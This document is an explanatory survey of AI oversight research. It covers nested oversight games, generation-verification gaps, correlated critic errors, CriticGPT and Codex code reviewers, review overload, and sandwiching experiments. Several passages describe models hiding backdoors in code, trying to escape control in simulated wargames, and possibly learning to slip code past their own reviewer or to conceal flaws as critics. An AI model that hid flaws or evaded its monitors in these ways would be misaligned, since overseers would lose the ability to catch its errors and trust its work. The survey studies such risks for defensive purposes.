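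| Game | What Houdini does | Steeper slope | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides its role from a group of villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues before a judge for an assigned side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a backdoor in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape control in a simulation | Guard | 9.4% |

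In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they oversaw did. In Debate, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, but the debaters' hardly rose. These results favour the view that checking can outpace generation when the two models are equally capable.

The success rates are much less favourable, and even Debate's is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. These rates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Nested oversight works only if every step does, so its overall success rate is the product of the rates for the steps. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time. Adding a step narrows the gap between each model and the one it checks, but it also adds another chance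 to fail. Leike's recursive reward modeling also works in levels and involves a similar trade-off.

The estimates at 400 points are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues assumed that the straight lines continue beyond the tested range. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since far surpassed. The researchers also note that the games are simplified and that Arena ratings measure general ability imperfectly.

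Backdoor Code is the only game where Houdini's slope is steeper, but the result is less worrying for oversight than it seems. The stronger models were better saboteurs because they were better programmers, and there is no sign that they were better at concealment. Houdini starts with a correct solution to a competition programming problem and alters it to misbehave on one particular input. Many attempts fail before any Guard sees the code, because the altered program doesn't work as intended. More capable models produced more working backdoors, so *f* rose with ability, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard, so *c* did not fall.

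It is unclear whether this would hold for models trained to deceive. Engels and colleagues only prompted models to deceive, partly because outsiders can't fine-tune many of them. A model rewarded for getting past a Guard might learn subtler tricks.

### How the gap varies with the task

Other researchers directly compare how well models check answers with how well they produce them, using questions with known answers. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. A common way to measure it is to filter a model's answers with a verifier and see how much accuracy rises.

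*Variation in Verification* (2025) examines this in three domains, varying the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the generators and verifiers. When GPT-4o verified every generator's answers, filtering helped generators of weak to medium strength the most, bringing them much of the way towards the performance of stronger ones.

This pattern would appear even if strong models' mistakes were no harder to catch. Suppose that a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Filtering would raise the accuracy of a generator that is right 10% of the time to 23%, a gain of 13 points. A generator that is right 40% of the time would reach 64%, a gain of 24 points. One that is right 90% of the time would reach 96%, a gain of only six points, because it had few mistakes to remove. Finding out whether checking has fallen behind requires comparing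 the share of each generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is 30% for all three in this example.

Gaps between checking and generating are easiest to explain on tasks where a solution can be checked directly. In 3-SAT, for example, anyone can check a proposed solution one clause at a time. But a person who doesn't know when a battle took place can't confirm a date by studying it, so one might expect models to verify facts no better than they state them.

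The evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of several benchmarks that found no gap between checking and generating answers for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own controlled experiments with invented facts found a robust gap, but only over a certain range of exposure to a fact during training. The earlier comparison could therefore have found no gap because the models had seen the facts too often, and it does not show that facts have no gap. Models may well recognize a fact before they can recall it, as a person may be unable to name an actor but know the right name on hearing it.

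The gap on facts may be a temporary advantage. *The Future of Facts* also describes a proposal that verification and generation converge when a model trains on answers it has itself approved, because the model learns to produce what it could previously only recognise. This complicates any plan that relies on a lasting advantage for the checker, since developers use that advantage to improve the generator. The checker has to keep improving by some other means, such as new data or help from outside the model.

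The same source cites documented cases, on a different class of task, where generation appears to be ahead of verification. It also cites work by Stroebl and colleagues showing that methods relying on the gap are fragile when the verifier makes mistakes. These findings fit the sign changes that Saunders and colleagues found between addition and 3-SAT. A model's gap varies by task, so a good result on mathematics or logic is little evidence that the same model can check a claim about history.

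### Critics that make the same mistakes

How many flaws a critic catches depends on its average accuracy and on whether it makes mistakes on the same questions as the generator. For example, a critic that answers each question itself and objects whenever it disagrees with the generator will miss any error that both models make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

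$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means the models overlap no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option in a multiple-choice question. If two models are both wrong but choose different options, that counts as disagreement.

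The researchers measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two broad benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so the results wouldn't just reflect companies training new models from their old ones. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes overlapped only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

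The consequences are easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. If the generator and critic have the same error rate *a*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$a^2 + \kappa\,a(1-a)$$

As a hypothetical example, if each model is wrong on 30% of questions and κ is 0.1, both are wrong on about 11% of questions, and the critic misses 37% of the generator's errors. If the error rate then falls to 10% while κ rises to 0.5, both are wrong on only 5.5% of questions. Fewer errors get through, but the critic now misses a larger share of the generator's errors, 55%.

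Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

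These results count against using one model as both summariser and critic, as Saunders and colleagues did, because such a critic shares the summariser's misconceptions as well as its knowledge. A critic from another developer might share fewer misconceptions, but Goel and colleagues found that this advantage is shrinking. They suggest that the gap between generating and verifying may be larger when the two models are more different.

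The study covers only multiple-choice benchmarks, and it does not establish that similarity causes the judges' bias. To do that, the researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. Writing a critique may also reveal mistakes that a model would make when answering directly, as the consistent advantage of critiquing over generating in 2022 suggests. The overlap between two models' answers is therefore only a rough guide to what a critic would miss.

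### Critiquing the critique

If an answer is too hard to criticise directly, a person might still be able to judge someone else's criticism of it. A critique of a long proof identifies the step that matters, so a reader can concentrate on that step. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the answer itself, and whether each further level of critique is easier than the one before.

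In one experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 for each of five tasks. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others saw two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants saw both answers and two critiques of them, and criticised the critiques. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. People took about the same time at each level.

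Much of this improvement could come simply from combining more people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort. By their estimate, one critique of critiques takes as much work as five direct answers, because it builds on two answers and two critiques.

| Task | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
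|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil-service questions | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques did at least as well as the votes on every task, which Wen and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis. But the advantage over a vote among critiques is small. It amounts to less than two of the 64 questions on every task except mathematics, where it is between two and three, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The results show more clearly that people benefit from seeing others' work than that each new level makes the job easier.

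The participants had similar abilities, so this part of the study did not test supervision of a stronger system. Wen and colleagues tested that by giving the same people questions that most of them found too hard, along with answers and critiques from two versions of the Qwen2.5 model. On the mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time.

| Accuracy in mathematics | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (72B) |
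|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| People given the model's answers | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| People also given its critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| People also given its critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% |

With both versions of the model, people who saw its answers and critiques did better than they did unaided and better than the model alone. They beat the smaller model by ten points and the larger by seven. The three-point difference is too small to show whether oversight was falling behind, but this is one of the few experiments in which human overseers worked with models of different strengths on the same questions.

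The extra level of critique did not help here. Accuracy dropped slightly with both models, and it dropped on an English test with the smaller model. These drops are small enough to be chance, but Wen and colleagues also found that models had notable limitations when they did the higher-order critiquing themselves. The likely reason is that another level helps only if the critiques beneath it are good. In the experiment with human critics, each level added a competent person's judgment. When the model supplied the lower levels, the people at the top read a third round of comments from a model that was not very good at making them.

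## Critics trained to find bugs in code

After its 2022 experiments with summaries, OpenAI turned to code. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's answers. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as its own, but reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Many software companies have since adopted AI reviewers, but AI now also writes their code faster than people can check it.

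### How planted bugs became training data

McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data, keeping those where at least half of the answer was Python code. Contractors edited the answers to plant subtle bugs, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, the original function made a list of *n* separate empty lists. The contractor replaced this with `[[]] * n`, which repeats the same list *n* times. The output looks right until someone adds an item to one of the lists and it appears in all of them.

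Contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, and were supposed to keep it only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or hallucinated problems, and on its overall quality. The researchers used the overall rankings to train the critic with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

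Planting bugs in the code made contractors' ratings of critiques more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to compare against. The researchers suspect that disagreement over ordinary code is why critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

The last step was a search. The researchers repeatedly made the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, kept the most promising continuations, and ended up with 28 candidate critiques. They chose the one with the highest value of

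$$R + \lambda k$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *k* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. At the usual setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because collecting data and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive.

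### A path check that lets in the wrong files

The paper's main example starts with a request for a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer converts the requested path to its full form and uses Python's `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`. This stops some attempts to get out of the directory but not others:

| Requested path | What the check compares | Result |
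|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | `/safedir/notes.txt` | Allowed, correctly |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused, correctly |
| `/safedir-old/notes.txt` | `/safedir-old/notes.txt` | Allowed, wrongly |
| `/safedir/link`, a link to a file elsewhere | `/safedir/link` | Allowed, wrongly |

CriticGPT identified both ways users could exploit the check, symbolic links and similarly named directories. A reviewer can confirm the directory-name flaw by creating a folder called `/safedir-old` and running the program. The flaw is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, as Leike's argument predicts.

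CriticGPT's suggested fix is less reliable than its diagnosis. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` "or a more robust method". That function compares whole directory names, so it can distinguish `/safedir-old` from `/safedir`. But it looks only at the text of a path, so a reviewer who adopted it would still leave the program able to follow a link out of the directory, unless the program first worked out where the link leads.

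The same critique also included complaints that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were. In another example, CriticGPT criticised an encryption program for importing a library under the wrong name and for ignoring a tag that shows whether anyone has altered the message. The researchers note that at least one problem in that critique is hallucinated, but a reader who didn't know the libraries would have to look them up to tell which. Some criticisms take much longer to check than others, and a false one can take as long as a true one.

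### Better than the contractors

The contractors who reviewed code without help reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code and consult manuals. This makes them a stronger baseline than the 2022 labelers, who averaged about six minutes per summary in an early trial.

Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's answers, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. (OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the study, also gives a figure of 63%, but that one compares CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT.)

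Preferences partly reflect style, so the number of bugs caught is better evidence. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely have outperformed the models of the time. The critic therefore beat the reviewers whose judgments OpenAI used in training, but not necessarily the best programmers.

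Training the critic also took much less compute than getting the same improvement from a larger model. The researchers estimated, by extrapolating, that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic did without the search.

The 30-fold estimate applies only to planted bugs, which the critic had trained on, so it doesn't measure how much critic training helps with the mistakes that models actually make. On natural bugs, the critic without the search could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. The search made its critiques more complete.

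The researchers also trained separate models to classify code as altered or unaltered, continuing the 2022 comparison between recognising a bad answer and explaining it. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that the classifiers didn't capture all the information the model had about the code.

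### Who is doing the checking

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with a form that already contained its comments. They often deleted comments and sometimes reworded them, but seldom added any. Other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unassisted people about 60% of the time.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing hallucinated problems and nitpicks, though the teams still reported more of these than unassisted people did. On natural bugs, the teams balanced completeness against false alarms better than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting the researchers tried.

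In effect, people reviewed the model's list of bugs and relied on the model to check the code. This is useful, but it protects much better against a critic that reports too much than against one that reports too little. If the critic overlooks a flaw, or a future critic deliberately conceals one, people working this way will probably miss it too.

The way the contractors received the comments may have encouraged this division of labour. Someone who starts with a finished review may not search as hard as someone who starts without one. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, almost all working professionals. The developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems that ranged from duplicated code to wrong calculations.

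The developers wrote a third of their reviews without help and a third with the help of a review by GPT-4. For the remaining third, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

| Review the developers received | Planted problems it listed | Planted problems in their final reviews (median) |
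|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| GPT-4's | 42% on average | 50% |
| The complete one | 100% | 100% |

Developers who were given GPT-4's review found hardly any planted problems that it hadn't already listed. They mostly commented on lines mentioned in the review, whereas developers working alone commented on a wider variety of lines. If the developers with the review had searched as well as those working alone, and if they and GPT-4 had found problems independently, the two together should have reported about 71% of the planted problems. The realistic figure is lower, because some problems are easy for everyone to find.

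With GPT-4's help, developers reported 11.8 problems per review, compared with 7.7 without it. Two other developers judged the extra problems from GPT-4 to be less serious than the bugs planted in the code. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, including one in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

Neither kind of help saved measurable time, even when the review was complete, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest saving. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, but how people respond to a list of comments may change more slowly than the quality of the comments.

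The two studies agree fairly well. In both, a person working with the model found about as much as the better of the two found alone. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, and with its help they did as well as it did alone. GPT-4 was no better than Tufano's developers, and they did no better with its help.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has written their own comments, but developers may not like that. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start over one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

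### Answers that had passed as flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

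It is tempting to conclude that assisted reviewers find four times as many serious problems, but the percentages refer to different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a share *s* of all the answers, the assisted reviewers found serious problems in

$$0.24 \times s$$

of them. If *s* were 25%, this would come to 6%, the same as without assistance. If CriticGPT flagged half of the answers, the assisted reviewers found twice as many problems as the unassisted ones. The two percentages alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

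The assisted contractors had also just read an argument that the answer was bad, and some may have accepted a hallucinated problem. A fair comparison would give the same flagged answers to reviewers who hadn't seen the critiques, and would check both groups' verdicts independently.

The test suggests that a critic can help decide which answers to check again. If the contractors' verdicts are right, a reviewer will find about 24 serious problems in 100 flagged answers, compared with about six in 100 answers chosen at random.

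### Where the evidence for CriticGPT stops

The code in the study was short, with answers averaging between 300 and 400 tokens, roughly a page, and none of the tasks involved navigating a large codebase. The researchers didn't study bugs whose cause is spread over many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

Both sets of bugs differ from what a reviewer typically has to find. People invented the planted bugs, which were more severe and harder to spot than the natural ones. The natural bugs came from a model, but they were easier to find than average because a contractor had already caught each of them. Natural bugs that reviewers usually miss matter most for oversight, and only the test on "flawless" answers came close to including them.

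McAleese and colleagues also tried a task where the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's judgment. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques didn't significantly help them.

The researchers suspect this was because they generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution. A failed solution selected this way looks much like a correct one, and the critic couldn't spot its bugs. They used an early critic without the search, so a stronger one might do better. Still, this experiment was the most direct test of whether critiques help people choose the better answer, and like the 2022 study, it found no clear benefit.

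McAleese and colleagues did not train ChatGPT on the assisted reviews to see whether its code improved. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and therefore a better model. They acknowledge that critics could also introduce consistent biases. If a critic always objects to a harmless programming style, for example, the model will learn to avoid it.

### An AI reviewer in daily use

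By late 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it as part of Codex, its coding agent. The team says CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, was unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, and the team found that both abilities help it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

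The AI reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. In October 2025, the reviewer also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

The team decided that avoiding false alarms mattered more than finding every bug, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is correct, *S* what a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional harm of a false alarm. The expected value of the comment is

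$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes five more. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worthwhile if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 12 minutes to fix, the chance has to be at least 88%, so a good reviewer doesn't mention most suspected minor bugs.

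When a missed flaw could be catastrophic, *S* is so large that, by the same formula, even an unlikely suspicion deserves attention. A reviewer tuned for ordinary programming will not report some suspicions that someone guarding against sabotage would want to hear. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction for training, where they accept more false alarms because automated checks don't use up a developer's patience.

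Their main evidence from daily use is how often developers act on the comments:

| Code under review | Comments that led to a change |
|---|---|
| Written entirely by Codex | 46% |
| Written by people | 53% |

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive.

These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because a developer may agree with a comment and still decide the change isn't worth making, or may accept a comment that is wrong. To measure false alarms, the team had people assess comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. A version of GPT-5 that saw only the changed lines found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The specially trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

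Acceptance rates also vary a lot between tools. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a rate of 40% for a Google tool and 73.8% in another study, although pull requests in that study took longer to close. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which developers left about 60–70% of AI comments unresolved. These rates probably depend as much on developers' habits and the kinds of comment a tool makes as on its accuracy.

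OpenAI pays attention to the difference between 46% and 53% because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The reviewer might have the same blind spots as the writer, or the model might learn to get code past its own checks. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is still similarly effective on both kinds of code. That conclusion is reasonable for the comments the reviewer makes, but acceptance rates don't measure the bugs it misses.

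In another test, the team took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the new reviewer caught with less computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code, it caught a large share, which supports the claim that checking can take less computation than generating. But the test also gives more reason for concern, because the reviewer consistently caught more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the team reduced the computation. This is what one would expect if the model had trouble detecting its own mistakes, but it isn't proof, because the bugs in the two sets may differ in difficulty.

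### More code than people can read

A critic can get better at judging each piece of code while reviewers fall behind on the total. Suppose that developers submit *N* changes, of which a share *f* contain a flaw. If people review a share *r* of the changes and catch a share *c* of the flaws in those, the number of flaws that get past them is

$$M = Nf(1 - rc)$$

Most of the experiments described so far measure *c*. The share that people can review depends on how many hours they have, *H*, and on how long each review takes, *t*:

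$$r = \frac{H}{Nt}$$

If *N* triples and nothing else changes, *r* falls to a third. AI help can prevent this only by reducing *t*, and the available experiments offer little evidence that it does. Labelers in 2022 took about as long with critiques as without them, and so did the developers in Tufano's experiment.

More flaws can get through review even when the code improves and reviewers catch a larger share of the flaws in what they review. Suppose a team reviews 90 of every 100 changes, 20 of the 100 are flawed, and reviewers catch half of the flaws in the changes they review. They catch nine, and 11 get through. A year later, the team has 300 changes and reviews 200. Only 10% of changes are now flawed, and with AI help reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in what they review. Of the 30 flawed changes, they catch 12, and 18 get through.

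Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, calls it the "oh no zone" when AI's ability to produce code outgrows people's ability to verify it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had roughly doubled it, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

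The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

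Those percentages hide how much the absolute numbers changed. The table shows roughly what they imply for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew about as much as the number of reviewers. Nearly all of the additional code was accepted either with an approval without comment or with no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that finds nothing wrong, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

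Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before and did not have to reverse a larger share of them. Developers who submitted AI-written changes did not follow them with bug fixes disproportionately often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and any code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The data can't show whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, human review had never caught much, or the damage takes longer to appear.

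Human review at the firm also remained slow. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026. The firm kept up by sending fewer changes through human review, and late in the study it began to approve some automatically after an AI review. It adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending, so other companies may see less growth in code and less pressure on reviewers.

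Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. The survey can't show that AI review caused this, and the interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

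Forty-seven per cent of respondents said they now settle more often for a less thorough review than they want, while 19% said they do so less often. One developer said of colleagues who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Respondents also said that code authors had become less able to explain or justify their changes. This undermines one condition of Christiano's claim about software, that the checker gets a clear explanation of how the software works.

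The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests in AI research projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use, a share that hardly changed after coding agents appeared. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submit a lot of code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that when people and AI wrote a pull request jointly, developers usually closed it without an explicit review.

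One response is to have AI decide what people should look at. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of those asked about their AI use had it prioritise parts of a pull request, and 13% had it prioritise whole pull requests. CriticGPT's results on "flawless" answers suggest that this could make each hour of review more productive. But then nobody reads the code the critic doesn't flag, so the team misses any bugs the critic misses. To estimate how many, a company would have to give people a random sample of the unflagged changes and enough time to review them properly.

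## Sandwiching: non-experts supervising a model that knows more than they do

The contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT were programmers, and with more time they could have found many of the bugs without it. Sandwiching experiments deliberately create a harder situation, in which the model knows things that its supervisor doesn't. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions more accurately than either they or the model could alone. When later researchers gave people questions about which they knew almost nothing, the advantage over the model disappeared.

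### Laypeople, doctors and a model in between

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. She started with the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, which had trained on so much text about illness that it could plausibly give better health advice than people get from strangers on Reddit. But it didn't reliably do so, because OpenAI had trained it to continue a text the way a random internet user might. Cotra called such a model "narrowly superhuman" and asked how people with less knowledge than the model can get it to use everything it had learned.

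To get good medical advice from a model, Cotra suggested that laypeople supervise it, with whatever help researchers can devise, and that doctors judge the result. Laypeople's ratings alone won't be enough, since laypeople may reward advice that merely sounds right. Doctors' ratings might work, but researchers would learn nothing from them about supervising a model that knows more than any doctor. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. If the laypeople's judgments come to match the doctors', the help has made up for the knowledge the laypeople lack.

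In the discussion of her proposal, Cotra agreed with a reader that researchers should keep the experts out of training and not use any data from them. This condition is hard to meet. Another reader worried that medical advice would be too easy a test, because a developer could train the model on advice written by experts.

Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, where no program can score the result. She excluded Go, which computers play better than any person, because the result of each game provides an exact training signal. She hoped that methods that worked across several subjects and levels of expertise would keep working after models surpassed the best experts. She acknowledged that her suggested projects did not directly address a model that behaves well during training and turns against people later.

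### Two loops

The Anthropic team, led by Samuel Bowman, turned the proposal into a protocol involving the model, the non-experts who supervise it, and the experts. In the inner loop, the non-experts use some oversight technique to get good work out of the model without help from the experts. The loop ends when they decide they trust the result. In the outer loop, the experts grade that result, and the researchers use the grades to improve the technique before starting again.

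The non-experts have to commit to their answers before they learn whether they are right. Anyone supervising a system more capable than every expert would have to do the same, but nobody could run the outer loop for them.

The protocol also suggests a natural measure of success. If *A* is the model's accuracy alone, *T* the accuracy of the non-experts working with it, and *E* the experts' accuracy, then

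$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{T - A}{E - A}$$

A value of 1 means the non-experts did as well as experts would have, and 0 means they did no better than the model alone.

### A hundred questions and a chatbot

The experiment was simpler than the protocol. Participants just talked to the model, a technique the team called a trivial baseline. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant.

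The two tasks were both multiple choice with four options. MMLU has exam-style questions on subjects such as law and sociology. QuALITY has questions about texts of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole text. The "experts" on QuALITY are therefore ordinary readers with enough time. A reader of Cotra's proposal had suggested this shortcut of creating non-experts by rushing people through a task they could otherwise do.

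Four participants on each task answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could reset the conversation at any time to clear the model's earlier replies, which was useful because the model tended to defend a mistake once it had made one.

The researchers also tested the model alone in several ways. It did best when it wrote 20 attempts at reasoning through the question and answered based on the one that a reward model scored highest.

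| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants closed about 40% of the gap between the model's best setting and experts on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY. A vote among the four, weighted by how confident each person was, closed about 51% on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY.

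The gain over the model was consistent. Every participant scored above 71% with the model's help, which is better than the model's best setting on either task. The share of the gap closed is less certain, partly because each condition had only 100 questions. The 90% for experts on MMLU is also an untested guess at how a committee of specialists would do. If the true figure were 85%, individual participants would have closed half of the gap.

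Scores from voting with the model should also be compared with scores from voting without it. On MMLU, four people voting without the model scored 66.0%, matching the model's best setting. Pooling their answers gave them about half the benefit that an individual got from using the model. On QuALITY, voting barely helped people without the model, who scored 50.0%, but it added nine points for people with it. Perhaps different conversations with the model had turned up different parts of the text.

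### How people questioned the model

One MMLU question required naming the type of deed provision that limits how a buyer may divide land. The model first called it a restrictive covenant, which was not among the options. The participant reset the conversation, asked the model to define three of the four options, and then asked which of these fitted a restriction on lot size. The model chose "negative covenant". The participant then checked the fourth option, reset the conversation again, and gave the model the whole question. The model gave the same answer, which was correct.

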